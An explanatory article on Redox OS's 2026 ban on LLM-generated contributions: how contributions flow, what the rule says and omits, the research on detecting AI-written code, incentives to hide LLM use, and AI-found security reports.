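# Redox OS's ban on contributions written by language models

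## Redox OS and how outside contributions reach it

Redox OS is a free, Unix-like operating system that a community of programmers writes mostly in the language Rust. Jeremy Soller published the first version in April 2015 and still leads the project. In March 2026 Redox stopped accepting contributions generated by large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text and code and can write both. The rule covers bug reports and written descriptions as well as code. Its practical effect depends on how outside contributions normally get into Redox and who spends time on them along the way.

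### The system and the people behind it

Redox is "Unix-like", meaning that it follows the conventions of Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing around 1970. Linux and macOS follow them too, so a program written for one such system can often run on another if someone recompiles it (translates its source code into machine instructions again). Redox has its own kernel, which shares no code with Linux, but it offers part of the standard Unix programming interface through a library called relibc. Many Linux programs therefore need only recompilation to run on Redox, according to *Why a New OS?*, a chapter of the project's handbook. Others need more changes, and much of what volunteers do for Redox is adapting these programs.

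The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, and in Linux it includes the drivers and file systems. A microkernel like Redox's does only the minimum, chiefly coordinating running programs and dividing memory and processor time among them. Drivers and other services run as separate programs with limited rights, so if a Redox driver crashes, the system can restart it and carry on. The design also keeps the most sensitive code small. Redox OS's *How Redox Compares to Other Operating Systems* put the kernel at around 25,000 lines in 2024. The Linux kernel has tens of millions, most of them in drivers.

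Rust is the other half of the safety argument. Its compiler rejects code that breaks certain rules about memory use, which catches a large class of mistakes before the code runs. Redox's developers attribute the vast majority of security holes in operating systems to such mistakes. They give no figure, though the general claim is common among security engineers. The compiler therefore does part of a reviewer's work, but it can't check whether a driver sends the right command to a graphics chip. Low-level code also needs passages in which the programmer switches off some of the checks, which Rust marks with the word "unsafe", so a person still has to review both.

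Redox is far from finished. In April 2025, Redox OS's *FAQ* called the system "alpha/beta quality" and not ready for daily use, and advised people to keep no sensitive data on it without a proper backup. The developers will release version 1.0 once they consider all the system's programming interfaces stable. The latest numbered preview, 0.9.0, dates from September 2024. By October 2026, Redox could run the image editor GIMP and the official compiler for the language Go, according to *Redox gets Go, GIMP, and more* (Holwerda, 2026) on the news site OSnews. Three weeks earlier, *Another month of Redox improvements* (Holwerda, 2026) had counted Redox among the few alternative systems that might "one day" be a contender for general use. Most people who run Redox today are presumably testing it or helping to build it. A bad change does less damage there than it would in Linux, on which banks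 and hospitals depend, but there are fewer people to find it.

Soller, who leads Redox, also works for System76, an American company that sells computers with Linux on them and develops COSMIC, a desktop environment (the windows, panels and basic applications that a user sees). Redox uses COSMIC's desktop applications, and COSMIC has its own ban on LLM contributions. Redox is a community project rather than a System76 product. It asks its users for donations, and volunteers do much of the work.

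### What people contribute, and on what terms

A Redox OS contribution guide from before the ban listed many ways to help. Programmers could port software, fill gaps in relibc or improve the command shell, and the developers had labelled some tasks "good first issue" for newcomers. People who could not program could draw logos, icons and desktop backgrounds. "We'll try to find a way to use anything you have to offer", the developers wrote. A newer list in Mintlify's *General Questions*, a third-party copy of Redox's documentation, adds testing Redox on one's own hardware, writing documentation and reporting bugs. The list is on the same page as the ban, and Redox still wants newcomers, including people who have never written Rust.

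Redox's contributors don't sign employment contracts with the project, so an open-source licence sets out what people may do with the code. In such a licence, the copyright holders give everyone permission to use, change and pass on their work. Redox uses the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. Anyone may copy Redox's code, alter it and sell it inside a closed product, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Linux uses a stricter licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make their source code available on the same terms. So if a volunteer copies a passage from Linux into Redox, the project has no right to offer that passage under the MIT licence.

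Redox therefore has contributors agree to three terms: they own the copyright in their changes, they submit them under the project's licence with no extra requirements, and they understand them in full and will be able to respond to review comments. The first two concern provenance, meaning where code came from and who holds rights in it. Using an LLM makes the first term hard to agree to, because it is unclear who, if anyone, owns the copyright in what an LLM writes. QEMU's ban is based on that uncertainty. The third term, which has nothing to do with law, excludes code that the submitter can't explain, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

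Many projects use a standard text for the legal part, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the work under the project's licence. The Linux kernel, Docker and Git are among the projects that use it, according to OpenInfra Foundation's *Transition from CLA to DCO*. Contributors make the statement with a sign-off, a "Signed-off-by" line in the description of the change. Mauderer (2026) pointed out in *Adopt a Developer Certificate of Origin and an AI disclosure tag* that a person has to add this line on purpose, whereas the software fills in the author's name automatically. Responsibility then rests with the submitter. The coreboot project, which writes start-up software for computers, states in *Contributing* that it will remove or replace code that turns out to violate someone else's rights.

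### One change, from a volunteer's computer to the system

Suppose a volunteer wants to run a Linux program on Redox, but the program won't compile because it calls a function that relibc doesn't have yet. The volunteer decides to write the function.

Redox OS's *Creating Proper Pull Requests*, another chapter of the handbook, lets the volunteer start on a change this small straight away. For a larger change, the developers recommend first opening an issue, which is a bug report or feature request in the project's public tracker, so that everyone can discuss the plan in one place before anyone spends a month on it. Changes to Redox's architecture also need a written proposal in a collection called Request for Comments.

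The volunteer then makes a personal copy of the source code on GitLab, the web service where Redox keeps it, downloads that copy, and adds the function in a new branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone. To test the function, the volunteer follows the handbook and builds the system, then starts it in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. One of the two virtual machines suggested in the handbook is QEMU, a project that also bans contributions written by language models. Other people's changes may have gone into the main version by now, so the volunteer pulls those in and checks that everything still builds and starts. This might take an evening or several weeks, and so far only the volunteer has spent time on the contribution.

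The volunteer then opens a merge request, which is a proposed change that waits for the project's approval. GitHub calls this a pull request, and Redox's handbook uses both names. The volunteer fills in a template, describes the change, and posts a link to it in Redox's chat room for merge requests. Without the link, developers may miss the request. GitLab sends notifications by email, but the older guide, in its advice on issues, says these get lost among service messages and spam, and that most developers don't keep GitLab open in their browsers.

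In many projects, a server builds and tests each merge request before anyone looks at it, a practice called continuous integration. Once set up, these checks use machine time but almost no human time. They are more limited for an operating system than for most software, because a driver for a particular laptop needs that laptop for a real test. Redox's handbook makes contributors responsible for the basic checks. The older guide also suggested that they run Rust's code formatter themselves until the project had a server to do it.

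A maintainer, who can accept or reject contributions, then has to read the change. In the relibc example, the maintainer would check whether the function does what the Unix standard requires, including when something goes wrong, whether it fits the code around it, and whether any "unsafe" passages really are safe. This can take longer than writing the function did, since the author at least knew what the code was meant to do. If the maintainer asks for modifications, the volunteer announces in the chat that changes are coming, switches the merge request from "Ready" to "Draft", makes the changes, announces that they are done, and switches it back. The volunteer must not add anything to a merge request while it is marked "Ready". According to the handbook, this procedure keeps reviewers from spending time and effort on changes that are still in progress, which suggests that they have little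 time to spare.

Reviewing a change takes a maintainer's time whether or not the change is accepted. A good change gives Redox a function it didn't have before, but an hour spent rejecting a bad one produces nothing. For most of the history of open-source software this was tolerable, because a bad change had usually taken its author some hours too, and few people kept submitting them for long.

If the maintainer approves the change, it goes into the main version. Anyone who then builds Redox from source gets the new function, as do users of the next numbered release.

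Contributors promise to answer review comments, but Redox's terms make no provision for upkeep after that. If the volunteer has moved on, a maintainer has to repair the function when it turns out to have a bug or when something around it changes. Ported programs also need updating, because the upstream project (the original one, from which Redox takes the software) keeps releasing new versions. Redox has already seen developers leave OrbTk, a toolkit for building graphical programs on which it once relied. OrbTk went into maintenance mode when they moved to other projects, and according to the older guide, Redox was adopting two outside toolkits, Iced and Slint.

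### LLMs and coding agents in March 2026

A programmer can ask an LLM for a function and paste in the answer. A coding agent is an LLM that works through a programming task by itself, editing files and running tests. When Redox adopted its rule, agents could already do most of the volunteer's steps described above. Given the error message from the failed compilation, an agent could search relibc's source code, write the missing function, build the system, read the new errors, try again, and write a fluent description for the merge request. The result was often right, but it was sometimes wrong in ways that only a careful reader would notice. The maintainer's steps still took about as long as before, at least for maintainers who read the submissions themselves.

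Programmers who discussed the rule on Hacker News (2026), a popular forum, described the problem in similar terms. One commenter argued that code used to be proof of effort but no longer was, because an LLM could quickly produce a plausible-looking pull request. Another expected maintainers to use LLMs themselves, because the tools are useful, but to ban contributors from using them, because a maintainer can't review how well a stranger guided the model. These are impressions, unsupported by measurements, but the worry was widespread by then. LWN, a news site that covers Linux and free software, wrote in its outlook for 2026 that many projects had spent part of the previous year trying to decide whether to accept LLM-generated code. The Zig programming language project already had a strict ban.

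Rules of this kind depend on the distinction between AI-generated content, which an LLM wrote, and AI-assisted content, which a person wrote after using an LLM for something else, such as finding a bug or checking a draft. If an agent writes the relibc function, the function is AI-generated, even if the volunteer reads every line before submitting it. If the volunteer asks an LLM why the program won't compile, learns that a function is missing and writes it by hand, the function is AI-assisted.

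A single submission can contain both AI-generated and AI-assisted work. NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* (2026), from a Dutch organisation that writes internet software, requires a human author for all code and documentation, but lets people include an LLM's suggested fix in a bug report because it can help locate the fault. The suggested fix is AI-generated. If a developer uses it to find the fault and then writes a different repair, that repair is AI-assisted, and the policy allows it. Redox's rule mentions only generated content and has no such exception for bug reports.

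## What the Redox rule says and what it covers

The rule is two sentences long, about sixty words. Redox's developers put it in CONTRIBUTING.md, the file where open-source projects conventionally keep instructions for contributors. They had made the change by 10 March 2026, when a Hacker News user, pjmlp (2026), posted the news under a headline that began *Redox OS has adopted a Certificate of Origin policy* and included the phrase "a strict no-LLM policy". The post drew 156 comments.

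The project announced the ban again in its March status report, published in April. OSnews' *Redox sees another months of improvements* (2026), dated 9 April, covered that report and noted that the site had already written about the ban separately. *Redox OS Draws a Line* (2026), a blog post from 10 April, presents the rule as new in the March report, so anyone who relies on it will date the rule a month late.

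Short accounts of the rule have also changed its scope. A headline in OSnews' *Redox OS Archive* mentions only code, although the rule covers text too. Phoronix's *Redox OS establishes AI policy to forbid contributions made using LLMs* (2026) described a policy against contributions "relying on large language models". That description would exclude a patch (a proposed change to the code) from someone who had only asked an LLM to explain an error message, but Redox's own wording would not.

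### The wording, clause by clause

Redox refuses contributions "generated by LLMs", but the developers don't define "generated". Suppose a volunteer gets a draft of a function from an LLM and then rewrites half of it. DebOps, a project that automates the running of Debian servers, would still count the function as the LLM's creation under its *LLM-Generated Contributions Policy*, however much the volunteer edited it. The image-processing library libvips refuses content made with AI "in whole or in part", according to Open Source Says No, a website that catalogues such policies and last checked Redox's on 12 October 2026. The PDF tool pdfcpu refuses only work "created substantially by AI tools". Redox doesn't specify a degree, so a maintainer could read its rule as strictly as libvips's or as leniently as pdfcpu's.

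The rule also applies specifically to LLMs, which the developers note are sometimes called "AI". Redox accepts artwork, and many image generators are not LLMs. MonoGame, a framework for making games, explicitly includes art in its ban, whereas Open Source Says No lists Redox's ban as covering code, documentation and issues. An AI-generated wallpaper may therefore fall outside the rule's wording, though the maintainers probably wouldn't welcome one.

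Under the next clause, maintainers will close content "clearly labelled as LLM-generated". The label can come from the submitter or from the submitter's software, since some coding agents add a line that names the model as co-author of the change. Redox refuses LLM-generated contributions whether or not they are labelled. The label only lets a maintainer close a patch without first working out who wrote it. A commenter called throwaway2037, writing under pjmlp's post, thought that the word "clearly" made the policy less strict, and asked about submissions that hide their origin, but the word describes the label and does not limit the ban.

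The developers list issues, merge requests and merge request descriptions as examples of such content. If a volunteer writes a function by hand but has an LLM write the description, and labels it as such, a maintainer will close the whole merge request. This is stricter than it may look, since the description is the part many programmers would most like to hand over. The wording doesn't stop the volunteer from resubmitting the function with a description they wrote themselves. Replies to reviewers are not on the list. They presumably count as submitted content, but a maintainer can't close a comment like an issue. Open Source Says No also quotes a policy from Meilisearch, a search engine, that explicitly mentions comments.

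When a maintainer closes a merge request on GitLab, it leaves the list of changes waiting for approval, but its page remains and a maintainer can reopen it. Redox's developers promise to "immediately" close work labelled as written by a language model, even if the patch is correct and well tested.

The heavier penalty, a ban from the project, is for "any attempt to bypass this policy", such as deleting an agent's label before submitting, even if the attempt fails. Someone who honestly labels LLM work loses only that submission. Redox doesn't specify how long a ban lasts, who decides on it, or whether it extends from GitLab to the chat rooms.

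The developers also declare the policy "not open to discussion", although they ask for written proposals and public debate on changes to the system's architecture. The phrase applies to the policy itself, and the wording doesn't forbid a contributor to dispute whether a particular patch came from an LLM.

### What Redox left out

Redox gives no reasons for the rule. *Redox OS Draws a Line* attributes it to the burden on reviewers, which is plausible but is the blogger's own inference.

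Without a stated reason for the rule, it is harder to decide cases where the wording is unclear. If the developers mainly want to save reviewers' time, they have little reason to object to a careful bug report that an LLM translated from Portuguese. If they worry about copyright, a few lines of LLM-written code are a problem, but the bug report hardly is. If they object to LLMs on ethical grounds, they might refuse both.

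The rule has no exception for people who use an LLM because they write poor English or have a disability, and no procedure for appeals. The developers don't explain how a maintainer should decide whether an unlabelled patch came from an LLM, or how sure the maintainer has to be. Fyrox, a game engine also written in Rust, rejects any pull request that its maintainers suspect came from an LLM, according to Open Source Says No. Redox's developers also don't mention code merged before March 2026, so contributors can't tell whether LLM-written code from before then may stay.

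Redox's ban doesn't distinguish between outsiders and maintainers. It covers "contributions", which on an ordinary reading includes what maintainers submit. Meilisearch bans only external contributions, so its own developers are free to use LLMs. The Redox rule doesn't seem to apply when a maintainer asks an LLM for a second opinion on someone else's patch, because the maintainer isn't submitting anything.

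### The certificate of origin

The certificate of origin in pjmlp's headline is most likely the three terms that Redox's contributors agree to, which cover copyright, licence and understanding. Mintlify lists them as "contribution terms", without calling them a certificate of origin, and treats contributing as agreement. The terms add to the MIT licence a statement from each contributor about where the code came from. If the statement is false, the project can identify who made it.

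The name resembles that of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), but the two texts differ. Under the DCO, a contributor certifies one of three things: that they wrote the work, at least in part, and have the right to submit it; that they built on existing work whose open-source licence permits this; or that they received the work from someone who certified the same. The contributor also accepts that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. Oniro, another operating-system project, reproduces this clause in its guidelines.

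Redox's terms are shorter than the DCO and stricter about ownership, because each contributor claims to be "the copyright owner of these changes". A programmer whose employer owns the code could make the DCO statement with the employer's permission, but couldn't truthfully make Redox's. The same goes for someone who passes on a friend's fix. Read literally, Redox's terms exclude these people, though its developers may not have meant to.

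A maintainer can test a contributor's promise to understand their changes just by asking a question, whereas applying the LLM ban to an unlabelled patch requires establishing that an LLM wrote it. A commenter under pjmlp's post, lifis, wanted projects to ban people who tell reviewers "I don't know, the AI did it like that". Anyone who gives that answer has already broken Redox's terms.

The ban excludes code that the terms might allow, such as an LLM-written function that the submitter fully understands. It would also exclude the output of an LLM trained only on suitably licensed code. Another commenter, stuaxo, imagined a model trained only on GPL code, whose output would carry the same licence. Someone could train a similar model on MIT-licensed code, which would suit Redox's licence, but Redox would still refuse its output.

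### Six submissions

If the volunteer who needs a new function in relibc has a coding agent write it and says so in the merge request, a maintainer closes the request at once. The volunteer keeps access to the project and may write the function by hand instead, although Redox gives no guidance on how much the new version has to differ from the agent's.

Now suppose the volunteer leaves the label off, a maintainer merges the function, and months later the volunteer mentions on a blog that an agent wrote it. The contribution broke the rule, but the penalty depends on whether the volunteer was trying to bypass the policy. A volunteer who knew the rule and kept quiet was trying to bypass it and faces a ban. The outcome is undecided for a newcomer who had never opened CONTRIBUTING.md, since that person wasn't trying to bypass anything. What happens to the function is also undecided, because closing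 a merge request doesn't remove code that has already been merged, and Redox has no provision for removing it.

A patch that a person wrote with autocompletion is harder to judge, partly because "autocompletion" covers different tools. An ordinary code editor can complete a function's name by looking it up in the source code, which involves no LLM and so isn't affected by the rule. GitHub Copilot and similar tools use an LLM to suggest one or more lines of code. Under pjmlp's post, the commenter aleph_minus_one asked whether Redox was now restricting which editor plugins contributors may install. It isn't, because the rule applies to what people submit. But if a volunteer types eighty lines and accepts five from Copilot, an LLM did generate those five, and the rule sets no threshold, so it's unclear how Redox would treat the patch. Mentioning the five lines may get the whole request closed,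 and leaving them out of the description may look like an attempt to bypass the policy, so it is safer to switch the LLM's suggestions off.

Ports of existing software raise the same question on a larger scale. To port a program, a volunteer writes a recipe, a short file that tells Redox's build system where to get the source code and how to compile it. The volunteer submits the recipe, while the program's own code stays upstream. If a person wrote the recipe and any accompanying patches, the rule's wording allows the port, even if an LLM wrote parts of the program. Another commenter under pjmlp's post, hparadiz, was "100% certain" that upstream code Redox relies on already contains LLM-written code. The commenter offered no evidence, but it is a reasonable guess. According to OSnews, Redox had ported Node.js, a large system for running JavaScript programs, only the month before. If the ban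 extended upstream, someone would have to trace the origin of the code in every such program and in the libraries it uses.

The answer changes if the volunteer copies upstream code into one of Redox's own components, for example by adding a function from another C library to relibc. The function is then part of the contribution, so the rule excludes it if an LLM wrote it. The volunteer also can't claim to own the copyright, regardless of who or what wrote the function.

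Whether Redox accepts a bug report depends on who wrote the text. Suppose an LLM reads through relibc and notices that a function mishandles an empty string, and a volunteer confirms this and writes the issue unaided. The rule's wording clearly allows this AI-assisted issue. This is important for security, where researchers now use LLMs to look for flaws. Open Source Says No records a stricter policy at stb, a collection of small C and C++ libraries, whose developers refuse even bug reports that AI has "reviewed or analyzed".

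Redox's permission is narrow, though. If the volunteer pastes in the LLM's explanation of the bug, or a test program it wrote to trigger the bug, part of the issue is LLM-generated. Oddly, the terms don't require the volunteer to check the LLM's finding, because the promise of full understanding applies to changes, and a bug report contains none.

It is unclear whether the rule should cover an issue that a volunteer writes in Portuguese and an LLM translates into English. aleph_minus_one also asked about this under pjmlp's post. The rule names issues and makes no exception for translation, so its wording allows a maintainer to close the issue. One can also argue that the contribution is the bug report, which a person made, and that the LLM only translated it. Many translation services now run on LLMs too, and their users may not know it. The volunteer could avoid the problem by writing in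 imperfect English, but the maintainer would find the report harder to understand.

NLnet Labs and SDL, a library that many games use for graphics, sound and input, also ban AI-written code, but their rules cover the use of AI to find bugs in more detail. SDL's developers let people use AI to identify problems if a human writes the solution. They ask reporters to make sure they understand the AI's output, because in their experience it often describes faults that don't exist. All three projects would accept a handwritten report of a real bug that an LLM had found. If the reporter added the LLM's proposed fix and labelled it as LLM-generated, NLnet Labs would still accept the report, but a Redox maintainer following the rule would close it.

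## Whether a ban that is hard to check can work

Redox's developers closed their policy to discussion, but other programmers debated it under pjmlp's post on Hacker News. The thread is a good record of the arguments, but it doesn't reliably show how common each view is, since people with strong views are the most likely to comment. Several commenters thought that Redox couldn't enforce the ban, and one worried that an unenforced rule puts honest people at a disadvantage. Defenders of the ban replied that projects have rules even though people can break most of them in secret.

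### How well software recognises AI-written code

One commenter predicted that Redox would have to close its development to outsiders or use LLMs to filter what they submit. The test of such filters closest to Redox's situation is in *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses 7.8 million commits (saved changes, each with a short message) from 1,226 projects on GitHub. Coding agents often sign their commits, so the researchers could identify those from five agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. They removed the signatures and tested whether detectors could still pick out the agents' commits in projects the detectors had not been trained on. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits in this test. The best detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from an agent.

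In a batch of 1,000 commits, agents would have made 59 and people 941. The detector would flag about 88, of which 29 came from agents and 59 from people. A maintainer who rejected all 88 would reject about two human commits for every agent commit and still let 30 agent commits through. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers counted every unsigned commit as human, and some presumably came from agents. The detector's flags would also be more reliable if AI-written work were more common. If agents made 30% of commits and the error rates stayed the same, about three in four flagged commits would be from agents. The share among Redox's unlabelled submissions is unknown.

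General-purpose LLMs did no better at identifying agents' commits. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol recognised more than 70% of them in a sample, but if agents wrote 5.9% of all commits, a realistic share, only about one in seven of the commits it flagged would have been theirs. All the detectors relied more on a commit's message than on its code, so a person who explains a change at length is more likely to be flagged. The detectors also did poorly on agents missing from their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, neither of the two detectors they tried found more than 2.4% of its commits.

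A detector can wrongly flag far fewer human-written files if its developers accept that it will miss more AI-written code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, set their detector to flag about 1% of human-written files by mistake, and tested it on code from recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On average, it caught 48% of the files that contained AI-written code. It caught 74% to 84% of the files that a model had written from a description, but only about 10% of those in which a model had filled gaps in a person's code. Programmers who use an LLM for part of a patch probably often produce files of the second kind.

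False alarms stayed below 1% on 19,445 files from before 2022, when hardly anyone used LLMs to write code. Only 133 were in Rust, and no version of the detector wrongly flagged more than one of them. This is encouraging for a project like Redox, though the sample is small. On a dataset from other researchers, the best version caught only 14.5% of the AI-written code at the same false-alarm rate.

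Detectors generally do worse on unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a test with two million samples from 77 models, researchers trained detectors on short algorithmic programs in three languages, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software. Out of a possible 100, random guessing scored 46 and the best trained detector scored 43. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose LLM without this training, scored 62 on a smaller sample. The samples that every trained detector got wrong were all written by people and attributed to an AI. An operating system has little in common with short algorithmic programs, so a detector trained on them would probably do badly on Redox.

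Some results look much better. Orel and colleagues note that the best detectors scored above 80% on CodeMirage, a 2025 test with code from ten models. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, with a score of 97% across 33,580 requests. But agents had submitted all of them, so the score doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a person's work for an agent's. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports a much smaller test, in which two published detectors classified almost everything as AI-written. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose LLM, did far better, but the test had only 18 human-written programs, and the AI-written ones came from older models.

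If Redox's maintainers banned people on a detector's result alone, they would ban some who had done nothing wrong. Detectors may still help them choose which patches to read first, which is the use Horikawa and colleagues recommend.

### What maintainers can do without a detector

People can't always tell whether a person or a language model wrote a patch. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the commits carried no agent's signature, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

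However, the maintainer didn't need to be right. An open-source project has no duty to merge anything, and a volunteer can refuse to review 8,770 lines from a stranger, whoever wrote them. A written rule mainly shortens the argument after a refusal. One of the ban's defenders on Hacker News described it as a sign to point at when somebody submits whatever an LLM gave them. The maintainer can close the request with a link to the rule, whereas without the rule they might have to read the code to explain what is wrong with it.

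*Redox OS Draws a Line* concedes that nobody can reliably detect AI-written code, but argues that the rule still removes the obvious cases and shows newcomers what kind of contributor Redox wants. There are many such cases. In the projects that Horikawa and colleagues studied, about 170,000 commits between June 2025 and August 2026, around 6% of the total, carried a signature from one of the five agents. A Redox maintainer could close a merge request with such a signature in seconds. But most of those projects presumably allowed agents, and people have less reason to keep a signature where it gets their work rejected.

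Another reply compares the ban with older rules about copying. A contributor can paste code from a project whose licence forbids it, and a maintainer will usually not notice. Redox's contributors promise that they own the copyright in their changes, and the maintainers mostly have to trust them. If someone discovers the copying, the project can remove the code and exclude the contributor. The ban on LLM-written work also depends on trust and occasional discovery. One commenter wanted contributors to strengthen the promise by signing it on paper and posting it. Another replied that nobody would contribute under such a procedure, and that it would still guarantee nothing.

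### The incentive to leave the label off

The rule puts contributors who disclose LLM use at a disadvantage, because a maintainer closes labelled work and may merge the same work without a label. One exchange under pjmlp's post seems to show this happening elsewhere. A programmer complained that fixes an LLM had written for a Zig image library would never get upstream because of Zig's ban. Somebody looked up the example and found that the library's maintainers had already merged the fixes, from a pull request that didn't mention an LLM. It isn't clear that Zig's ban applied to that library, but the programmer evidently thought it did.

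A small calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a volunteer has an LLM-written patch that Redox would merge if nobody discovered its origin. If the volunteer labels it, a maintainer closes it, and the volunteer gains and loses nothing. Let G be what a merged patch is worth to the volunteer, B the cost of a ban, and p the chance of discovery. Leaving the label off is then worth, on average:

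(1 − p) × G − p × B

The result is positive whenever p is less than G / (G + B). All the inputs in the table are invented. A merged patch is worth 1, the chance of discovery is 10%, and only the loss from a ban varies.

| Contributor | Cost of a ban | Average result without the label | Chance of discovery below which hiding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a single patch | 0.25 | +0.875 | 80% |
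| Occasional contributor | 4 | +0.5 | 20% |
| Regular contributor | 20 | −1.1 | about 5% |

A regular contributor who is banned from the project loses years of standing, but a ban hardly threatens someone who submits one patch and doesn't plan to return. The penalty is therefore weakest against the people maintainers know least about. It is weaker still if they can return under another name, and a commenter pointed out that bans only work if each person has one identity.

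The volunteer can also write the patch by hand. If that takes effort worth E, the result is G − E, which beats hiding the LLM whenever E is smaller than p × (G + B). With the invented numbers, the occasional contributor does better writing by hand if E is less than half of what the patch is worth. The regular contributor does better writing by hand whenever the patch is worth the effort. For everyone else, coding agents widen the gap in effort between writing by hand and using an LLM, because they make using one almost effortless.

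The calculation assumes that every contributor weighs the odds of being caught, but many don't. Some follow a project's rules because they are the rules, or because they would be ashamed to deceive people they work with. For them the ban works even if the chance of discovery is zero. The calculation also assumes that there is only one chance of discovery, although a contributor can give the secret away years later. It also leaves out false accusations, so it overstates the benefit of following the rule if a maintainer may suspect a handwritten patch too.

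Some commenters did not mind hidden LLM use and recommended a policy of "don't ask, don't tell". They argued that nobody needs to know how a patch was written if the contributor can explain it and vouch for its quality. Reviewers would spend no longer on such a patch than on a handwritten one, but any doubt about copyright would remain, because it depends on the code's origin, even if that is hidden. Under a disclosure rule, which admits AI-generated work if the contributor labels it, contributors would lose much less by admitting LLM use than they would under a ban.

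### Security flaws that an LLM reports

Redox also closes issues written by an LLM, and some of those may describe real security flaws. During 2026 people began using AI to find very large numbers of flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A separate count for the whole of 2025 came to 48,150. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers saw monthly disclosures more than double, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

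Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI, but this is his estimate, since few entries record how someone found the flaw. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for vulnerabilities in general. Most reports that a maintainer closes unread would therefore never have led to an attack, but the maintainer can't know in advance which ones would.

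Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published the best record of what such reports mean for maintainers. Anthropic says it used a model called Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May 2026 it opened a public ledger and put the number of findings at 23,019, according to The Next Web. By then it had reported 530 serious ones to maintainers, who had fixed 75. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

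In May, the number of fixes was low partly because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But five months into the project, VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed findings in the ledger, spread over 113 projects. More findings had been withdrawn or were duplicates than had been fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

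If Redox received reports of that quality, its volunteers would have to investigate five to fix one vulnerability. Under the ban they can close all five without investigating, but they lose the real one unless the finder describes it again in their own words. Doing so takes little effort for someone who has studied one flaw, and it makes them look at the finding before a maintainer does. Someone who scans hundreds of projects would have far more to rewrite and may not do it.

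A closed issue also remains readable to anyone on GitLab, including people who would like to use the flaw, unless the reporter marked it as confidential. For now the damage would be limited, because Redox isn't ready for daily use. As more people come to depend on it, a discarded report could do more harm. An exception for security reports would then probably be worth the time it takes to read them, perhaps on the condition that the reporter has reproduced the flaw.

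### Approving people instead of patches

Maintainers who can't tell how somebody wrote a patch can still decide whose patches to read. A commenter under pjmlp's post expected projects to move towards requiring newcomers to get approval before submitting anything. One such system, Vouch, was already running. Mitchell Hashimoto released it in February 2026, and Ghostty, the terminal program he created, uses it.

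Vouch works from a text file that lists the people a project trusts and those it has excluded. A newcomer to Ghostty first opens a discussion and explains, briefly and without AI, what they want to change and why. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer is added to the trusted list and can open pull requests. The software closes pull requests from anyone who isn't on that list. A project can also adopt other projects' lists, so a person trusted by one project doesn't have to start again at another. Ghostty doesn't ban AI-generated code outright, but the system would work just as well for a project that does.

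The maintainer reads a paragraph instead of a patch, which might take two minutes instead of an hour. Approval also changes the incentives in the table above. A stranger has little to lose from being banned, someone who had to introduce themselves and wait for an answer has a little more, and someone with a good reputation across several projects has much more. Vouch can't show where code came from, so an approved contributor can still submit LLM-written work. It therefore helps a project that is short of reviewers more than one that is worried about copyright.

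A system like Ghostty's makes contributing harder for newcomers. A volunteer who wants to add a function to relibc can now write it in an evening and submit it. Under such a system, the volunteer would first have to ask permission and wait, perhaps for days, with only a plan to show. Shy people and people who write poor English may give up at that point, even though their code would have been fine. Shared lists can make a mistake worse, because someone unfairly excluded from one project may be excluded from others too. Another commenter feared that projects would stop accepting outside contributions altogether, and that programming would lose an entry route that had required only talent.

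Redox already has a mild version of this check. According to its handbook, an administrator has to approve every new GitLab account, and applicants say in a chat room what they want the account for. This is meant to keep out spam bots, so a real person with any sensible answer gets in. Redox could ask for more, such as a first task or a recommendation from an existing contributor. But it invites people who have never written Rust, and few of them would know a contributor who could recommend them.

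## Redox since the ban

The rule is still in force almost nine months after Redox adopted it. The developers have published a progress report for every month since, and these reports are the best public record of how the project has fared. But they list achievements, so they are a poor measure of the rule's effects.

### The rule in late 2026

*Which Linux distros have banned AI code?* (Gloor, 2026) lists Redox among the operating systems that refuse AI-written code. Gloor rechecked the whole list on 30 November. Gloor quotes the rule from Redox's handbook, while Open Source Says No took it from CONTRIBUTING.md, so newcomers can find the rule in either place.

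Both quotations begin with the same words as the version from the March report that *Redox OS Draws a Line* reproduced in April: "Redox OS does not accept contributions generated by LLMs". Both end before the part about labels and bans. Nobody seems to have reported a change to that part, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

### What the developers built

Each monthly report is dated the last day of its month, even when it comes out later. The October report appeared in mid-November, as Holwerda noted with some irritation.

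In April the developers changed the start-up process so that Redox carries on booting when a driver fails or gets stuck, according to OSnews. This helps volunteers who test the system on their own computers, where an untried driver is most likely to fail. They also ported tmux, a program for running several terminal sessions in one window. (There has been a dispute over AI-written code in tmux, which also involves the operating system OpenBSD.)

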